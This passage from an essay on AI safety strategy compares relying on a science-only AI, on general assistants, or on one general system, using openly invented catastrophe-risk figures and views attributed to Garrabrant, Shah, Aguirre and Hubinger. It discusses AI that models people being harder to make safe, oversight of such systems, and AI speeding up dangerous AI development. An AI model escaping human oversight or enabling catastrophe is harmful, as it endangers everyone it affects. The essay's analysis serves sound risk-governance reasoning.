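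Simpler software could already do part of the job. City staff could write 200 answers to likely questions, have a doctor and an engineer check them, and let a small program choose the answer that best matches each letter. A formula could divide the costs between the city and the landlords. The staff would supply the knowledge about people, and the program could not invent a new appeal to a worried mother because it could only choose from the answers they wrote.

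Such a system would inform parents well but persuade few of those who object. It also couldn't predict which schools would resist, or find wording that both the union and the landlords would accept. Those tasks need a detailed model of people, and a system that had one would no longer be narrow in the way that makes a science-only AI safe. The city would have to give those tasks to its own staff or to a general assistant whose behaviour it had reason to trust.

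## How much of the benefit survives, compared with the alternatives

A city that leaves this work to its own staff avoids the assistant's faults but waits longer for clean air. It could instead have one general AI both design the air-disinfecting device and promote it. Whether using an assistant "undoes" the benefit of a science-only AI depends on how much risk each of these choices carries.

### Three arrangements

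Call the choices A, B and C:

- A: a science-only AI makes the discoveries, and people do all the deployment work themselves.
- B: a science-only AI makes the discoveries, and people use general assistants for the deployment work.
- C: one general AI system makes the discoveries and does the deployment work.

Let R_A, R_B and R_C be the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 20 years if the world relies on each arrangement. Moving from C to A lowers the risk by R_C − R_A, which is the whole benefit of the restriction. Moving from C to B lowers it by R_C − R_B. So the share of the benefit that people keep when they use assistants is:

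(R_C − R_B) / (R_C − R_A)

Nobody has measured these risks, so all the figures here are invented. Suppose R_A is 2 percent, R_B is 5 percent and R_C is 10 percent. The restriction could remove 8 percentage points of risk, but using assistants adds 3 of them back, which leaves 5/8 of the benefit. The table keeps R_A and R_C at these values and varies only R_B, the risk with assistants.

| R_B | Share kept | What it would mean |
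|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9/8 | Assistants make adoption safer than people alone would |
| 2% | 1 | Assistants add no risk |
| 5% | 5/8 | Assistants undo part of the benefit |
| 10% | 0 | The restriction achieves nothing once assistants are involved |
| 12% | −1/4 | One general system would have been safer |

The share could exceed 1 if, for example, assistants flagged early complaints that busy officials would have missed. It could also be negative if a general system refused disguised weapons requests that a science-only AI would fulfill. If R_A is as high as R_C, there is no benefit to preserve and the formula is not useful.

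The share of the benefit that survives also doesn't show how large the risks are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If all three risks were a thousand times smaller, people would still keep 5/8 of the benefit, but the assistants would add only 0.003 percentage points of risk instead of 3.

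### If people use assistants anyway

A defender of B can argue that A hardly exists any more. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models reach more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Many of the people who would do deployment work already use such systems. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* reports Gallup polling in which 43 percent of US public-sector employees said in late 2025 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 28 percent in mid-2024, though only 21 percent used it frequently.

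*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that AI was already helping to write 13.7 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by the third quarter of 2024. A city that chose A would have to keep its own staff from using a chatbot to tidy a letter, and it couldn't stop the landlords' lawyers from doing so.

This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk an arrangement adds to what would exist without it. Suppose informal use of assistants has already raised R_A from 2 to 3 percent. The share of the benefit kept then rises from 5/8 to (10 − 5) / (10 − 3), or 5/7. Delegation looks better, although the assistants are no safer and R_B is still 5 percent. If informal use kept spreading until R_A reached 5 percent, the share would be 5/5. A city could then correctly report that official delegation adds no risk, even though the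 risk without official delegation has more than doubled.

When the fraction changes from 5/8 to 5/7, delegation adds 2 points of risk rather than 3, so it matters less to a city official who has to decide this week. But the restriction can now remove at most 7 points rather than 8, so for a developer deciding whether to build a science-only AI at all, it had lost some of its benefit before anyone officially delegated anything.

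Both readings are correct, but they start from different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model against a world without modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. If they compare against the riskiest available models, each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The fair baseline for the city depends on whether it could realistically stop its staff from using assistants. It is 2 percent if the city could and 3 percent if it couldn't.

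### When small additions are not small

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published AI safety frameworks already take competitors' models into account when assessing risk. Some may weaken their own safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The researchers, who work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI, find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

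The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* makes the moral objection more strongly. It argues that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless. A commenter replied with a calculation in which one more reckless developer adds little risk. In it, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and it has only a 10 percent chance of having made its AI safe enough. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89 percent, compared with 86 percent for two developers and 72 percent for one. The third developer adds less than 3 points only because disaster was already so likely with two.

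Small risks, by contrast, combine to a total close to their sum. If 1,000 cities each hand their deployment work to assistants and each adds an independent 0.003 points of risk, each city's contribution is negligible on its own, but together they add almost 3 points, which is the whole gap between A and B in the first example.

The marginal-risk argument also assumes that official delegation is merely more of what people already do. Scale is one reason to doubt this because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the harm from a model's mistakes grows with the number of people exposed to it. Suppose an assistant fails to mention the sore eyes in one letter in a hundred. It would mislead five households if city staff used it informally for 500 letters, and 600 if the city had it write to 60,000 households.

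Delegated work can also carry official authority. A mother has to follow a building code that an assistant drafted, whereas she can ignore a chatbot's answer about the lamp. But delegation might lower the risk where it replaces careless informal use with supervised use. A city that officially adopts an assistant can keep its drafts, restrict its access and have someone check its letters, none of which happens when an employee pastes a parent's complaint into a chatbot at home. In the survey that ITIF describes, over 70 percent of public servants used AI, but only 18 percent thought their governments used it effectively.

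The marginal-risk argument is weakest for early access to new technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, and needs the most scrutiny if it goes beyond the best existing systems. A science-only AI is worth building because it could produce designs that nobody else has. A billion people may have the same assistant as the city without having the design the city is promoting.

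Williams and colleagues also list the conditions under which a second risky model would leave the danger of misuse unchanged. One is that using two models together gives a malicious user nothing extra. B fails this condition by design, since people pair the two systems because each can do what the other can't. The marginal-risk argument is therefore fairly good for routine letters about an ordinary lamp, but poor for a campaign to adopt something as powerful as a new weapon.

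### What can go wrong without assistants

R_A was not zero, even in the invented figures. Physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that anyone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find chemists willing to develop it, while an AI tool could supply both the skill and complete loyalty. Leaving adoption to people does little to reduce this risk, since the user doesn't need a regulator's approval or a parent's consent.

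Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on which powerful tools anyone may release to the public, similar to those on details of nuclear technology. He also wants extra regulatory scrutiny for an expert virology AI, even one that is narrow and only answers questions. Under A, which subjects the system covers and who can use it matter at least as much as its lack of information about people.

People can also misjudge a result in good faith without AI. They put asbestos in schools in many countries, and a council could approve a lamp that slowly damages eyesight based on its own engineers' summary. An honest assistant that had read every test report might have warned them.

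The formula also leaves out the effects of delay, unless they include a catastrophe. Suppose the lamp is harmless and would prevent 1,000 infections a year in the city. If people working alone need three more years to install it, the delay allows 3,000 infections that the lamp would have prevented. Now suppose the lamp injures one in 100 children exposed to it. If people working alone would have exposed 10,000 pupils by the time doctors notice, and assistants would have exposed all 100,000, the delay prevents 900 injuries. The city can't know in advance whether its lamp is harmless.

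Aguirre admits that slower progress has downsides, including a longer wait for cures. He still favours waiting before building the most dangerous kinds of AI, because almost everyone could enjoy the rewards later, whereas a catastrophe might leave nobody to enjoy them. This is a strong argument against accepting even a small chance of extinction, but a weaker one against using an assistant that helps install air filters. People who die of an infection during the wait would also never receive those later rewards.

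Delay can raise the risk of catastrophe. If a severe pandemic arrived before people had installed the devices or agreed to use a new vaccine, R_A would include the deaths that faster adoption could have prevented. If R_A rises to 6 percent for this reason and B stays at 5 percent, the share kept becomes 5/4, which means people would be safer with the assistants than without them.

### Technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build

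Hubinger worries that a science-only AI could make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer, and this worry applies to both A and B. He calls the result a "vulnerable world", Bostrom's term. The science-only AI would still lack knowledge about people and might never misbehave, but other developers could use its inventions to build an AI that does.

Suppose a science-only AI designs a chip that makes training an AI ten times cheaper. The decision to manufacture it might rest with a few dozen executives and officials who could all see the profit, so chip companies would need very little persuading. Classroom lamps spread slowly because thousands of people have to agree to adopt them. Human adoption would do much less to slow down the chip, the invention that worries Hubinger most.

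The effect of easier AI development on this comparison depends on how much risk it adds under C. Suppose it adds 4 percentage points to the original risks under A and B. If a general system would add the same amount under C, R_C rises to 14 percent and the share kept is still 5/8. But a general system can also work on making later AI safe, which a science-only AI can't. If that work fully offset the extra danger, R_C would stay at 10 percent while R_A rose to 6 and R_B to 9, and the share kept would fall to 1/4.

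A full offset seems optimistic because people would have to place so much trust in the system that does the research. Under B, assistants could also do some of this research, which would raise the same problem of trust. Developers could instead keep the science-only AI away from computer chips and machine learning. This would block the obvious route to AI progress, but advances in materials or the mathematics of optimisation could still be used in AI projects.

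### Where the experts place their bets

In a 2021 conversation, Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that a very capable system would be much easier to make safe if it didn't model people. He saw a small but not negligible chance that such systems could be enough to save the world. He still wanted more research on them, because no other plan satisfied him either. He also thought the risks of this plan were more uncertain, so they might turn out to be lower than they looked.

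Shah was a little more pessimistic about each of these points, but he disagreed mainly because he thought he had a better option. He favored systems that learn from people and whose reasoning people oversee, and he considered such a plan more than a hundred times as likely to work. He preferred a likely plan that could halve the risk to an unlikely one that might remove more of it.

If oversight halved the risk of a general system, R_C would be 5 percent. B would then be no safer than C, so none of the benefit would survive. But better oversight should also make the assistants in B safer. If it also halved the 3 points of risk they add, R_B would be 3.5 percent. Half of the benefit would then survive, but the full benefit would have shrunk from 8 points to 3. So the more Shah's approach succeeds, the less there is to gain from science-only AI under any arrangement.

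Shah saw value in steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. In B, AI does both kinds of work, and the assistants do the kind he preferred to steer AI away from. He might still accept B, since he was fairly confident that people could oversee systems that deal with humans.

The figures so far assume that the world relies on the chosen arrangement. One commenter on the conversation asked why companies would use a safer method if a cheaper one gave better results. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. If A is too slow to compete, most of the world may end up with C anyway. Suppose A has a 1 in 10 chance of replacing C, and B has a 1 in 2 chance because its discoveries spread faster. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.2 percent, if people back A, and 0.5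 × 5 + 0.5 × 10, or 7.5 percent, if they back B.

This may be the best argument for delegation, because it could persuade someone who accepts that assistants make the pair more dangerous. It works only if slow adoption is what holds science-only AI back. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the obstacle is instead how good general models already are at technical work. An assistant that persuades school boards would not make a science-only AI better at science.

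Aguirre, by contrast, objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants governments to stop anyone from building them, partly by limiting computing power. He proposes building "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of those three traits. Such a tool can still be dangerous, but he thinks people can manage it like a chainsaw, in a way they couldn't manage a pet tiger. He expects these tools to deliver almost everything people want from AI.

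His position is compatible with B. He would let people combine limited systems into a very general and very capable one, as long as no component comes close to having all three properties and people make the important decisions. A science-only AI could be such a component. The assistant is a harder case. The best assistants of 2026 are general, can prove major theorems and can work for days without help. They come much closer to the combination he would forbid than the chatbots of March 2025, when he published the essay. A city can't easily make its assistant less general or less intelligent, but it can withhold autonomy by having it write drafts and leaving the decisions to city staff.

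Aguirre also wants a guarantee for any autonomy a system has, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers can provide both for an aircraft part, but any figure for R_B would currently be invented.
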